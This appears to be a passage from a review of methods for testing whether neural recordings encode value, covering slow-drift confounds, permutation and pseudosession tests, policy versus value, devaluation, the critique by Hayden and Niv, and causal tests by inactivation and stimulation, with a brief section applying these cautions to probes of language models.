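The session permutation test detected only 29 per cent of the simulated neurons that did encode an action value, so a low count can't rule such neurons out. Still, this lack of sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The standard regression had detected 42 per cent of these neurons, so the permutation test found about two-thirds as many. If the original 32 per cent had all been value neurons like the simulated ones, around 22 per cent should still have passed. This is only a rough guide, since the threshold was stricter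 for the real data. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that the claim of action values in the striatum needed new evidence, but they did not claim that the striatum has none.

One proposed experiment can avoid the confound from slow drift by randomly mixing four colour-coded contexts, each with its own pair of reward probabilities. Once the animal has learned the contexts, the researcher regresses firing on the reward probabilities, which jump unpredictably from trial to trial and so can't follow the drift. In simulations, this design detected 59 per cent of value neurons and misclassified 8.5 per cent of random-walk neurons as value neurons, slightly below chance. Using values estimated from the animal's choices would reintroduce the problem, because those estimates change gradually.

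Harris points out that session permutation has its own weakness. If recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from day to day, neural activity will match behaviour from the same day better than behaviour from other days, even if the two are unrelated within a session. He also notes that a version which shuffles whole sessions needs at least five, because five sessions can be matched up in 120 ways and fewer sessions would give too few comparisons.

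### Pseudosessions

The test that Harris found most reliable doesn't need other sessions, but the experimenter must have generated one of the two series at random. Suppose a computer randomly decides when the better side switches from left to right. The researcher first measures how well a decoder predicts the actual sequence of blocks from the neural data. The computer then generates hundreds of new sequences, called pseudosessions, by the same random rule, and the researcher refits the decoder to each one using the same neural data. If the neurons have nothing to do with the blocks, the real sequence is another draw from the same rule, so the decoder should predict it no better than the pseudosessions. If the decoder does better on the real sequence than on 95 per cent of the pseudosessions, the result is significant at the 5 per cent level, however much the neurons drift.

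The largest use of this method so far comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that train mice on the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes its recordings from 139 mice, which yielded 621,733 units, including 75,708 well-isolated single neurons. The mice turned a wheel to move a striped pattern to the centre of a screen. The pattern appeared on the left 80 per cent of the time in some blocks of trials and on the right 80 per cent of the time in others.

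Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, tried to decode how strongly an ideal observer would expect the pattern to appear on the right, given where it had appeared before. This expectation is not a value, but it changes slowly in the same way. Because the recordings drift too, they used pseudosessions instead of standard regression tests. They decoded the expectation from 73 of 242 brain regions, whereas about 12 would pass by chance at the 5 per cent level. When they added imaging data and applied a stricter correction for testing so many regions, 58 remained.

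Pseudosessions also show how much of a decoder's apparent accuracy comes from drift. In one session, a decoder using 160 OFC neurons appeared to explain 35 per cent of the variance in the expectation. The figure for a typical pseudosession was 7 per cent, so Findling and colleagues subtracted that and reported 28 per cent.

Action values are harder to test this way because they depend on the animal's choices as well as the computer's random draws. With a different sequence of rewards, the animal would have chosen differently, and the recording can't show how. Harris and Miller (2023) partly solve this problem in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* by keeping the choices and rewards that occurred and redrawing only what the experimenter randomised, in ways that fit both the earlier and the later events.

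One example asks whether a subject can see a stimulus that appears on the left or the right. Choosing the side with the stimulus earns a reward with 80 per cent probability, and choosing the other side earns one with 20 per cent. In a block where the stimulus is on the left 80 per cent of the time, a rewarded left choice implies a 94 per cent chance that it was on the left, so the researcher redraws its position with those odds. The test gave a false positive in 41 of 1,000 simulations of a subject that couldn't see the stimulus, and correctly detected sight in 948 of 1,000 simulations of a subject that could. The method doesn't extend directly to action values because they are calculated from the choices and rewards, which the test keeps fixed, so there are no values to redraw.

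### The reply from Shin and colleagues

The most direct response to Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein came from a group whose earlier studies the pair had criticised. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed recordings from 27 rats over 383 sessions. The rats chose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze for water, and the odds of getting it changed in blocks of about 40 trials. To look for action values, the researchers analysed neural activity in the last two seconds of the delay before each choice, excluding neurons that fired less than once a second.

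| Area of the rat brain | Neurons recorded | Neurons analysed for action value |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsomedial striatum | 466 | 196 |
| Dorsolateral striatum | 206 | 123 |
| Ventral striatum | 165 | 68 |
| Lateral OFC | 1,148 | 782 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 673 | 405 |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | 854 | 431 |
| Secondary motor cortex | 411 | 301 |
| Hippocampus (dorsal CA1) | 508 | 307 |

Shin and colleagues used four tests based on surrogate data, two of which replaced the behaviour. Session permutation paired each neuron with the behaviour from the other 382 sessions. Their version of the pseudosession test used 500 simulated sessions, in which a learning model fitted to the same rat made the choices. These simulations show what the rat would have done only to the extent that the model behaves like the rat. They acknowledge that the model might miss a slow change in motivation, for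 example.

The other two tests paired the real behaviour with artificial neural data. In Fourier phase randomisation, the researcher breaks a neuron's spike counts down into slow and fast waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them back together. The result varies as much as the original at every speed, but its peaks and troughs fall on different trials. The fourth test is a variant that also preserves the original distribution of spike counts.

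Shin and colleagues first tried the tests on simulated neurons unrelated to value. Ordinary regression classified more than 10 per cent of these as value neurons, about twice the chance rate, whereas all four surrogate tests stayed near 5 per cent. In the real data, pseudosessions and both phase tests found significant action-value signals in every area except the dorsolateral striatum, where the older methods had found none either. Session permutation tended to find fewer value neurons, but their share was still above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the OFC and the hippocampus. All four tests also found signals for the value of the chosen option in every area, around the time the rat learned the outcome.

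Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation was too strict for their experiment. Blocks were about the same length in every session, and the better arm always switched sides at the start of a new block. Sessions that began with the better arm on the same side therefore had similar values throughout, and sessions that began on opposite sides had roughly opposite values. A neuron that tracked value would correlate strongly with the values from many other sessions too, so its correlation with its own session might not stand out. Their pseudosessions had the same block structure and so the same problem. They conclude that the phase tests were probably more accurate for experiments with blocks.

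Harris found in simulations that phase randomisation produced far too many false positives with neurons that fired much more at the end of a session than at the start. A phase-randomised series always ends close to where it began, because every wave in it completes a whole number of cycles over the session. Randomised copies of such a neuron can't reproduce its trend, so they correlate less with slow changes in value, and the real neuron looks like a value neuron when it isn't.

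The two sets of simulations give different results because they assume different kinds of drift. In Shin and colleagues' simulated neurons, each trial's underlying firing rate kept 80 per cent of the previous trial's deviation from average, so about a tenth of a deviation was left after ten trials and almost none after a 40-trial block. Harris's simulated neurons could shift once and stay at the new level for the rest of the session. Shin and colleagues object that such simulations may not resemble real neurons, and they matched their own to the correlation between neighbouring trials in the recordings. But the drift that matters most for action values takes tens of trials, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein warn that researchers can't measure it reliably in sessions of a few hundred trials.

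The session permutation results are the stronger evidence, because that test uses each neuron's real drift instead of a model of it. The rats did one of two versions of the task, and running the test only with sessions of the same version gave similar results. Drift can explain many of the reported action-value neurons, but it probably can't explain all of the signals that Shin and colleagues found in the striatum, OFC and hippocampus. Their findings don't contradict the near-chance result in the other basal ganglia recordings, which came from different rats doing a different task. None of these tests can show whether a neuron encodes the value of an action or the probability of choosing it.

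### When a probe of a model has the same problem

Changes in thirst or a slipping electrode can't cause drift in a language model with fixed weights. If each prompt starts a fresh context, its activations also don't depend on earlier prompts. A probe fitted to thousands of separate task descriptions, like the one Gilg and colleagues trained, therefore avoids this kind of drift. Random order still helps if something else changes during data collection, such as a human rater's standards. The prompts also have to differ in substance, since fifty rewordings of one task are closer to one independent observation than to fifty.

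Successive turns of one conversation are more like successive trials with a rat. Each turn's activations depend on everything said so far, so they can carry slow changes in topic, tone and length. Suppose a model plays a 40-turn game for points, and a researcher fits a probe to the action value of one of its moves. Harris needed only ten drifting neurons to produce a false result, and the residual stream typically has thousands of dimensions. Some combination of those dimensions will probably follow almost any slow variable over 40 turns, and holding out a few turns at random won't expose the error.

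To avoid this, the researcher can fit the probe on some conversations and test it on others, with the weights unchanged. Session permutation also works here, by comparing the activations from one conversation with the values from another. With a model, unlike with an animal, the researcher can also restart from exactly the same point, draw a new sequence of rewards and let the model choose again. Each rerun is a real session, so the researcher doesn't need a second model to predict what the first would have done.

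Training checkpoints, the copies of a network that developers save as it learns, are harder to handle. Each one develops from the last, and many of a network's properties change steadily during training. If a probe's score and a model's preference for some outcome both rise across 20 checkpoints, the researcher has one training run, not 20 independent observations. Repeating the training from different random starting points gives more runs, but they may all follow a similar course. Permutation between runs would then be too strict, as it was for Shin and colleagues' similar sessions. Harris recommends randomising the timing of blocks between sessions. The equivalent here would be introducing the data meant to change the preference at a different, randomly chosen step in each run. If the probe's score changes at the chosen step in run after run, gradual drift is an unlikely explanation.

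## Is the decoded quantity value, or something that goes with it?

A neuron can pass every test for slow drift and still not encode value. Many things vary with an option's value, including the animal's readiness to choose it, and a neuron that tracks one of them will correlate with value across sessions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein treat this as a separate confound from drift, and demonstrate it by simulating an animal that learns to choose well without calculating any values.

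### A learner without values

The simulated learner stores a single number, W, which sets its chance of choosing action 1:

P(1) = 1/(1 + exp(−W))

This is the softmax rule with W in place of β(Q1 − Q2). At W = 0 the learner is equally likely to take either action, and a higher W favours action 1. After each trial, W changes according to a learning rule called REINFORCE:

ΔW = α(2R − 1)(a − P(1))

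R is 1 after a reward and 0 otherwise, so 2R − 1 is 1 or −1. The term a is 1 if the learner took action 1 and 0 if it took action 2, so a − P(1) is positive after action 1 and negative after action 2. The update to W therefore makes the learner more likely to repeat a rewarded action and less likely to repeat an unrewarded one. With α = 0.17, the rate used in the simulations, and W starting at 0, a rewarded choice of action 1 raises W by 0.085 and P(1) from 0.5 to about 0.52.

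This rule does not estimate the expected reward of either action. If the actions are rewarded with probabilities p1 and p2, the average change in W is 2αP(1)(1 − P(1))(p1 − p2). For a given P(1), this depends only on the difference between the two probabilities, so reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 push the learner towards action 1 as strongly as 0.5 and 0.1. A Q-learner would also prefer action 1 in both cases, but its value for that action would approach 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

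Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then fitted Q-learning to the learner's choices, as one would with a real animal. This gave them trial-by-trial estimates of two action values that the learner had never computed. They simulated neurons whose firing rates followed P(1), the learner's policy, and regressed the spike counts on these estimates. The standard analysis classed 38 per cent of the policy neurons as action-value neurons, compared with the 9.5 per cent expected by chance.

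The error comes from treating a non-significant correlation as no correlation. The analysis counts a neuron as an action-value neuron if its activity correlates significantly with exactly one of the two values. But P(1) rises with Q1 and falls with Q2, so every policy neuron is correlated with both. Because spikes are noisy, often only one of the correlations reaches significance. Suppose each has an independent 40 per cent chance of doing so. Then 16 per cent of policy neurons will show two significant correlations and 48 per cent will show exactly one. In a population that contains only policy neurons, the researcher would therefore report three times as many action-value neurons as policy neurons.

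In the simulations, adding the animal's choice to the regression reduced the share of policy neurons that were misclassified only slightly, from 38 to 36 per cent. The choice on any one trial is a single draw from the policy, so a neuron that tracks a 70 per cent chance of going left carries information that the choice doesn't. Some studies kept only neurons whose activity didn't correlate significantly with choice. This also treats choice as a substitute for policy, and 24 per cent of the policy neurons still passed this test.

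A decoder that reads out policy rather than value predicts what the animal will probably do, which its choices already reveal. It provides no evidence that the animal worked out what each action was worth.

### The sum and the difference

To separate the two, a researcher needs a quantity that depends on the action values but not on the policy. The sum of the values has this property if both vary by the same amount, because the covariance of Q1 + Q2 with Q1 − Q2 equals the variance of Q1 minus the variance of Q2. The four pairs of reward probabilities that Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used meet this condition:

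| Action 1 | Action 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The activity of a policy neuron should vary with the difference between Q1 and Q2 but not with their sum. A neuron that tracks how good the whole situation is, often called state value, should show the opposite pattern. A neuron that encodes Q1 should vary with both, since Q1 is half the sum plus half the difference. In simulations, 32 per cent of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5 per cent of policy neurons. A study therefore has evidence for action values only if more than 5 per cent of its neurons pass both tests.

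The test works only with the design that avoids drift, in which the pairs of odds come in random order and the researcher uses the actual odds instead of values estimated from choices. The animal must also have finished learning the odds.

Even then, the line between value and policy depends partly on definition. A neuron that follows Q1 minus half of Q2 would pass both tests, but it isn't obvious whether to call it a value neuron. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein say that researchers must decide in advance which mixtures count, and that any decision is arbitrary.

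Shin and colleagues used the sum and difference of action values to address the objection that their action-value neurons encoded policy instead. Depending on the area of the rat brain, 26 to 63 per cent of the neurons that responded to an action value also responded to the sum, and 13 to 43 per cent responded to the difference. In every area, signals for the sum were stronger overall than signals for the difference, which is hard to explain if the neurons encode only policy.

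The same analysis gives only limited support to the idea that neurons encode individual action values. In five of the eight areas, including the OFC and the ventral striatum, the neurons carried the sum and difference of the action values more strongly than the individual values. Shin and colleagues conclude that neurons in most areas carry a continuous range of mixtures of these signals instead of falling into separate types.

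Their rat data also don't meet the conditions for the test. The odds changed in blocks, and the values were estimated from the rats' behaviour, so drift could produce some of the correlations with the sum. Their percentages can't be compared with the 5 per cent threshold either, because they are shares of neurons already selected for responding to an action value.

Three monkeys provided cleaner data in a task where they chose between a smaller and a larger amount of juice. Yellow discs on the screen showed how many seconds they would wait for each. The delays varied from trial to trial, which removed slow changes in value. The neurons showed a similar mixture of signals. But the monkeys could read each option's value from the screen, so these neurons may encode the value of a cue instead of the learned value of an action.

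The sum has its own confound, because an animal facing two good options is likely to be more alert and to move faster than one facing two poor ones. A neuron that combined alertness with a preference for the left would correlate with both the sum and the difference, so it would be mistaken for an action-value neuron.

### Other things that rise with value

*The problem with value* (O'Doherty, 2014) lists several signals that researchers can mistake for value. A neuron may encode the identity of the expected outcome, the information a cue provides, or the bodily changes and movements that a reward causes. It may also reflect attention or salience (how strongly something stands out or demands a response).

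When an experiment has few options, a neuron that encodes an option's identity can easily be mistaken for one that encodes its value. Suppose a neuron fires at a different rate for each of three juices, for reasons unrelated to how much the monkey likes them. The three rates can fall in six orders. One matches the monkey's ranking and one reverses it, so a third of such neurons will appear to encode value. With four juices, the share drops to one in twelve.

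A decoder makes the problem worse, because if a population of neurons distinguishes the three juices at all, a linear decoder can usually be fitted to assign them any three numbers, including their values. The remedy is to test the decoder on options it was not fitted to, as Gilg and colleagues did with their probe.

Salience is hard to tell from value in experiments that only offer rewards, because a bigger reward is both better and more salient. Punishments separate the two, since a painful shock is salient but bad. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* measured people's brain activity as they anticipated rewards and punishments. Activity in the striatum and the anterior insula was high for both the best and the worst outcomes and low for those in between, as a salience signal should be. The effect of value in these areas was not significant, which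 doesn't rule out a weaker value signal, but researchers using only rewards could easily have mistaken the salience signal for value. A review, *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, also concludes that some regions linked to reward encode salience or motivational activation.

The evidence on attention in the OFC is mixed. In *Reward salience but not spatial attention dominates the value representation*, Zhang, Xie and Yang (2022) trained two monkeys to watch for a change in brightness at one of two pictures. The monkeys had learned to associate each picture with a different amount of juice. They attended to the picture they had to watch, but their OFC neurons mostly encoded the value of the picture worth more juice. Spatial attention can't explain this signal, but salience might, because the picture worth more was also more salient.

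McGinty (2019), in *Overt Attention toward Appetitive Cues Enhances Their Subjective Value*, reports that the longer monkeys looked at a cue for juice, the more likely they were to lick in anticipation. His earlier work found that shifts of gaze also change value signals in the OFC. A decoder could therefore give different readings for the same cue and amount of juice, depending on where the monkey looked. If looking at a cue makes the monkey want the juice more, that difference is a real change in subjective value, and a researcher who removed the effect of gaze would remove part of the value signal.

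Movement is easier to measure. Ottenheimer and colleagues, for example, looked for responses to odours beyond what licking could explain. But this kind of correction accounts only for movements the researcher recorded, and an animal expecting a reward may also tense its muscles or breathe faster.

### Choosing the worst

In most experiments on choice, people pick the option they like best. The most rewarding option is then also the one that best fits the goal, so a signal for fit with the goal looks the same as a signal for reward. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by changing the goal.

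In two studies of thirty people each, participants rated how much they would like to have each of a series of products. They then saw the products in sets of four. In some blocks they chose the one they liked most, and in others the one they liked least. The second study took place inside a brain scanner.

Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are good, and researchers had attributed this to reward. Frömer and colleagues found the same effect when people chose the best product in a set, but when people chose the worst, they took longer over better sets. This reversal also appeared in a follow-up study in which participants received one of the products, so it didn't depend on the choices being hypothetical.

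The brain results followed a similar pattern, with one exception. Suppose someone rates four products 9, 5, 4 and 2. When choosing the best, they pick the 9, which is 5.3 points above the average of the others. When choosing the worst, they pick the 2, which is 4 points below that average for the remaining items. A signal for the relative reward of the chosen item should therefore be positive in the first task and negative in the second, while a signal for goal fit should be positive in both, because the person picked the item that best suited each instruction.

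Frömer and colleagues examined the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, which earlier studies had treated as the brain's value network. Activity there increased with the chosen item's relative fit to the goal, but not detectably with its relative reward. A researcher who had fitted a decoder only to the usual task would have called this a value signal. On trials where people picked the worst product, the decoder would then have indicated that they especially liked their choice.

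The exception was a signal for how rewarding the whole set was, which kept the same direction under both instructions. It may reflect a general appraisal of the products, since people's ratings of how much they liked each set also depended on how rewarding it was, not on how well it fit the goal. The network therefore seems to carry some information about reward as well as the goal. Frömer and colleagues caution that brain scans average over many cells and that single neurons in these areas may encode the options differently.

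The design is easy to apply to language models. If a probe measures how much a model favours a task, its score for that task shouldn't reverse when the prompt asks the model to pick the least attractive task.

### Changing the value and leaving the cue alone

Devaluation changes how much a reward is worth to an animal without changing anything else about the task. For example, an experimenter trains an animal to get one food by pressing a lever and another by pulling a chain. The animal then eats its fill of one of the foods. In the test that follows, it can choose between the lever and the chain again, but neither delivers food. Otherwise, the animal could learn during the test that one of the foods has become less appealing.

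If the animal now avoids the action that used to earn the food it is full of, it must be combining its knowledge of which action leads to which food with how much it currently wants each food. Neither Q-learning nor REINFORCE can do this in its basic form, because both store the effects of past rewards, and eating a food outside the task doesn't change what they have stored.

The second food is the control. Different kinds of neuron should respond differently to the cues for the two foods:

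| What the neuron encodes | Cue for the food the animal is full of | Cue for the other food |
|---|---|---|
| The cue's appearance | No change | No change |
| A stored habit | No change | No change |
| General hunger or alertness | Falls | Falls |
| The current value of each food | Falls | No change |
| Attention drawn by a wanted food | Falls | No change |

Devaluation thus rules out several explanations that a correlation leaves open. Drift and tiredness would affect responses to both cues, so they don't explain why the response to only one falls. In *Encoding Predictive Reward Value in Human Amygdala and Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Gottfried, O'Doherty and Dolan found this pattern in people, using pictures that predicted smells. After they devalued one smell, responses in the OFC and the amygdala fell for the picture that predicted it but not for the other.

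The researcher also has to check whether choices change. In *Determining the Neural Substrates of Goal-Directed Learning in the Human Brain*, Valentin, O'Doherty and Dickinson fed people one of the foods they had been working for, then scanned them while they made choices without receiving any food. OFC activity differed strongly between choices of the action for the devalued food and choices of the other action. A signal that stays the same when a person's choices shift isn't tracking the value behind those choices. If the signal falls but the person keeps selecting the devalued action, the signal may track value while habit controls the choice.

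As the last two rows of the table show, devaluation can't separate value from the attention that value attracts. It also changes the value rather than directly changing the signal, so it can't show that the signal causes the choice. To show that, experimenters have to alter the neural activity itself.

### The case against value in the brain

Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that much of this research starts from an unproven assumption. They define value as a single number for an item's worth, on a scale called a common currency that applies to every kind of good. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and two drops of apple juice, for instance, the two offers should have the same value in the brain. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can work out such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this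 way.

Their first reason is that good choices don't require values. Someone looking for a flat could compare rents, take the cheaper one if the difference is large, and otherwise compare locations. Rules like this explain many of the odd choices people make in experiments. They can also lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale of value could produce. These choices would still be consistent from day to day, so consistency alone doesn't imply an underlying value.

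Learning doesn't require action values either. Hayden and Niv discuss the actor-critic model, which some neuroscientists believe the basal ganglia implement. The critic learns how good a situation is overall, and the actor learns which action to take. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always chooses a best action, but its weights don't show that two drops are better than one, or that the last two actions are equally good.

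An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) suggests that people may learn in a similar way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. Later they had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, even though the rewarding one was worth more. Hayden and Niv argue that people had learned which option to pick in each pair rather than what each option was worth.

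Hayden and Niv also question whether neural recordings show a value signal. In a 1999 study of the monkey OFC by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. Hayden and Niv think this response is more like a preference than a value, because it already reflects a comparison. They add that some OFC neurons fire more for better options, some fire less, and most show no relationship with value, as might be expected if the neurons encoded the identity of the options.

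Hayden and Niv also point out that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with value as they measure it. They propose testing whether a response has the mathematical properties of value. If one picture promises 0.1 ml of juice, showing two such pictures together should produce the same response as a single picture that promises 0.2 ml. The pair should be new to the animal, so that it can't have learned to treat the two pictures as a single object. The response also shouldn't change when the experimenter shifts the animal's preference by other means, such as repeated exposure to a picture.

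### How well the value account holds up

Many neuroscientists still hold that the OFC encodes value. In *The orbitofrontal cortex and emotion in health and disease, including depression*, Rolls says that the OFC represents the reward value of tastes, textures and facial expressions, and learns to represent the expected value of other things, including money. *Does the orbitofrontal cortex signal value?* describes reports of OFC signals that follow an animal's preferences regardless of what the cue looks like, what the reward is or how the animal has to respond.

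Defenders of value coding can explain Tremblay and Schultz's finding by range adaptation, which makes a value neuron's response to one reward depend on the other rewards. Hayden and Niv consider this explanation but find a preference code simpler. However, a pure preference code should carry little information about a single offer. Kimmel and colleagues showed monkeys only one offer at a time, and the monkeys' OFC neurons still encoded its size, largely separately from the decision to accept or refuse it.

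The same experiment replaced eight icons with a single one of equal worth, which is close to Hayden and Niv's test of adding values. But the monkeys had seen offers of eight icons many times, so they could have learned what the display was worth as a whole. Every offer was also for juice, so the experiment did not test whether the neurons use one scale for different goods.

Devaluation results are stronger evidence against the claim that animals learn only policies. When a person eats their fill of a food outside the task, the weights of a learned policy would not change, but OFC responses do. At least in these experiments, the brain seems to take into account the current value of a particular outcome.

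That still doesn't establish a common currency, because the OFC might represent the specific food while another area computes its value. *Lateral orbitofrontal neurons acquire responses to upshifted, downshifted, or blocked cues* reports that different groups of neurons came to respond to cues for more reward, less reward and, to some extent, the same reward. It concludes that this pattern doesn't fit a code for value that is independent of the outcome's features.

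Palminteri and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against value than Hayden and Niv suggest. Suppose the better rewarding option wins a point 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent, while the better punishing option loses a point 25 per cent of the time and the worse one 75 per cent. If people store each option's value relative to the average of its pair, the worse rewarding option is worth −0.25 and the better punishing option 0.25. A learner with relative values would therefore prefer the punishing option, the same mistake that a learner with no values would make. The result does rule out an absolute scale that people apply to every option, which is the kind of value Hayden and Niv set out to criticise.

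Their demand that a value signal stay the same when preferences change is also open to dispute. They cite evidence that OFC activity changes when experimenters shift people's preferences without changing any reward. But that is expected if the OFC encodes subjective value, because a person who comes to like a snack more values it more. The finding counts only against the view that the OFC encodes objective reward.

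Hayden and Niv are most convincing on the burden of proof, since even a reliable correlation with value in one task doesn't show that the brain assigned a number to each option and compared them. Their case that value is absent is weaker, because the OFC signals that follow satiety and offer size are hard to explain as a learned policy or a code for pictures. The common currency remains the least secure part of the value account. A direct test would fit a decoder to offers of one good, such as juice, and apply it unchanged to offers of another, such as food. A juice offer and a food offer that the animal chooses equally often should get the same reading, and feeding the animal one of the goods should shift the readings in step with its choices.

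A middle position is that the brain constructs values when it needs them. O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya (2021), in *The hierarchical construction of value*, argue that people break an outcome down into features, give each feature a weight and combine them into an overall judgement at the time of the decision. On this view, a decoder can correctly read a value that didn't exist a few seconds earlier. The lasting preference would lie in the weights, which a researcher could estimate only by varying the features one at a time and measuring how much each changes the decoded value.

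## Does the brain use the value signals that can be decoded from it?

A value signal that researchers can decode may play no part in the current choice. It could be a copy of a decision made elsewhere in the brain, or help the animal learn. To find out, researchers alter the neurons' activity and see whether the animal chooses differently.

### Adding spikes, silencing cells and destroying tissue

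Electrical stimulation makes neurons fire extra spikes. If neurons that encode the value of apple juice influence the choice, extra spikes from them should make the animal choose apple juice more often. A shift in the predicted direction is hard to explain as general disruption, which would be more likely to make choices erratic. But current can also excite nerve fibres that pass near the electrode, so the effect may arise in a distant area.

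Inactivation silences neurons temporarily. The drug muscimol silences cell bodies but spares passing fibres, and its effect can last a whole session. Optogenetics is faster and can silence an area for just the few seconds in which the animal chooses. Researchers make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light to switch off the target neurons directly or to switch on the inhibitory neurons around them.

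A lesion destroys tissue permanently, and some techniques also cut fibres passing through it, which Miller and colleagues describe as a complication in research on the OFC. Monkeys with OFC lesions had trouble crediting rewards to the choices that earned them. Later researchers used a toxin that kills cells but spares passing fibres, and they found no such deficit, even though their lesions also covered a neighbouring area. The deficit did appear after lesions of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* places the critical region at the OFC's outer edge, in area 47/12o. Monkeys with damage there tend to repeat whatever they chose while rewards were plentiful, whether or not that choice brought the rewards.

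If silencing an area doesn't change an animal's choices, the area may play no part in them, or another area may be doing the same job in parallel or may take it over within minutes. An animal that has practised a task for months may also respond from habit, even if it needed the area to learn the task. When silencing does change choices, the result can still mislead, because silencing one area can disturb others that depend on it.

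### A strong signal that the decision hardly needed

Work on vision shows that a signal can be decoded from a brain area even when the brain makes little or no use of it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) had monkeys judge which way a pattern was moving and report the answer by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons respond to motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where firing builds up as evidence for one answer accumulates.

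Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's firing follows the animal's choices when the stimulus stays the same. A neuron unrelated to the choice scores 0.5, and one that predicts it perfectly scores 1. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so anyone using decoding to find the source of the decision would have picked LIP.

Katz and colleagues then silenced each area with muscimol. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7 per cent over 21 sessions, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The drug had worked, because electrodes beside the injection recorded no activity and, in another task where the monkeys could look at either of two targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signals may be feedback from other areas or a product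 of long training. Conversely, Bari and colleagues found weak value signals in a motor area that mice need for their choices.

Measuring signals in an area before and after silencing its neurons can separate those that start there from those that arrive there. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* applies this method to the slow voltage changes that electrodes pick up in MT and another visual area, V4. A choice signal that persists after the local neurons fall silent probably came from elsewhere.

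Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues disputed the LIP result in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and tracked the effect trial by trial. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias faded almost completely by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next.

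LIP's neurons stayed silent throughout each session, so LIP itself had not recovered. Two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side when tested at the end. Jeurissen and colleagues concluded that other neurons had taken over the task, and that an inactivation with no effect cannot rule out a causal role.

This only partly answers Katz and colleagues, who looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that the smaller injections may have left enough working neurons to compensate immediately. They also suggest that the conspicuous stimulus in the earlier study gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence. But Katz and colleagues got the same null result with the standard moving dots.

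The two groups also measured somewhat different things. Jeurissen and colleagues found a bias against one side but no consistent loss of sensitivity to the evidence. They argue that one should expect a bias when the other hemisphere's LIP still works. Even so, their result is better evidence that LIP influences which side a monkey chooses than that the monkey needs LIP to judge the motion.

### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex

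In MT, neurons that prefer the same direction of motion sit together in columns, so a weak current can push a monkey towards one answer. The OFC has no such columns. In an interview published by Washington University in St. Louis, its researchers explain that a current in the OFC excites neurons that support both choices. Their laboratory found two ways to overcome this problem in experiments on monkeys choosing between juices.

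One way to test this uses range adaptation, the rescaling of a neuron's response to fit the range of rewards on offer. Suppose that two juices are equally good, and that juice A comes in amounts from 0 to 10 drops and juice B in amounts from 0 to 4. If the neurons for each juice use a range of 20 spikes a second, each drop of A adds 2 spikes a second and each drop of B adds 5. A current that adds 4 spikes a second to both groups is then equivalent to adding 2 drops of A and 0.8 drops of B. If the monkey uses these signals to choose, it should choose A more often.

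Choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, as predicted. The effect was strongest at 50 microamps, and the correlation between the shift and the difference in range was modest, at about 0.34 across 96 sessions. General disruption would not explain why choices shifted towards that juice in particular. The prediction also assumes that the rest of the brain interprets the spikes according to the current range, which a decoder with fixed weights does not do.

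The other way was to show the offers one after the other and stimulate during only one of them. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, report that this biased the monkeys towards the other offer. The likely reason is that neurons already firing fast for the visible offer gain fewer spikes from the same current. At 125 microamps, stimulation during the second offer also made choices noisier. But a current that strong may reach white-matter fibres, so the noise could have come from outside the OFC.

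Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamps. Leaving aside the effect of order, they modelled the probability of choosing juice B as

P(B) = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A))

where q_A and q_B are the amounts on offer. The monkey is indifferent when q_B/q_A equals exp(−a₀/a₁), which gives the relative value of the juices, while a₁ sets how steeply choices change around that point. Suppose an offer of B is 1.5 times as large as it needs to be for indifference. With a₁ = 4, the monkey takes it 95 per cent of the time, and with a₁ = 3, 89 per cent. The second monkey's choices are noisier, but the point of indifference can be the same for both.

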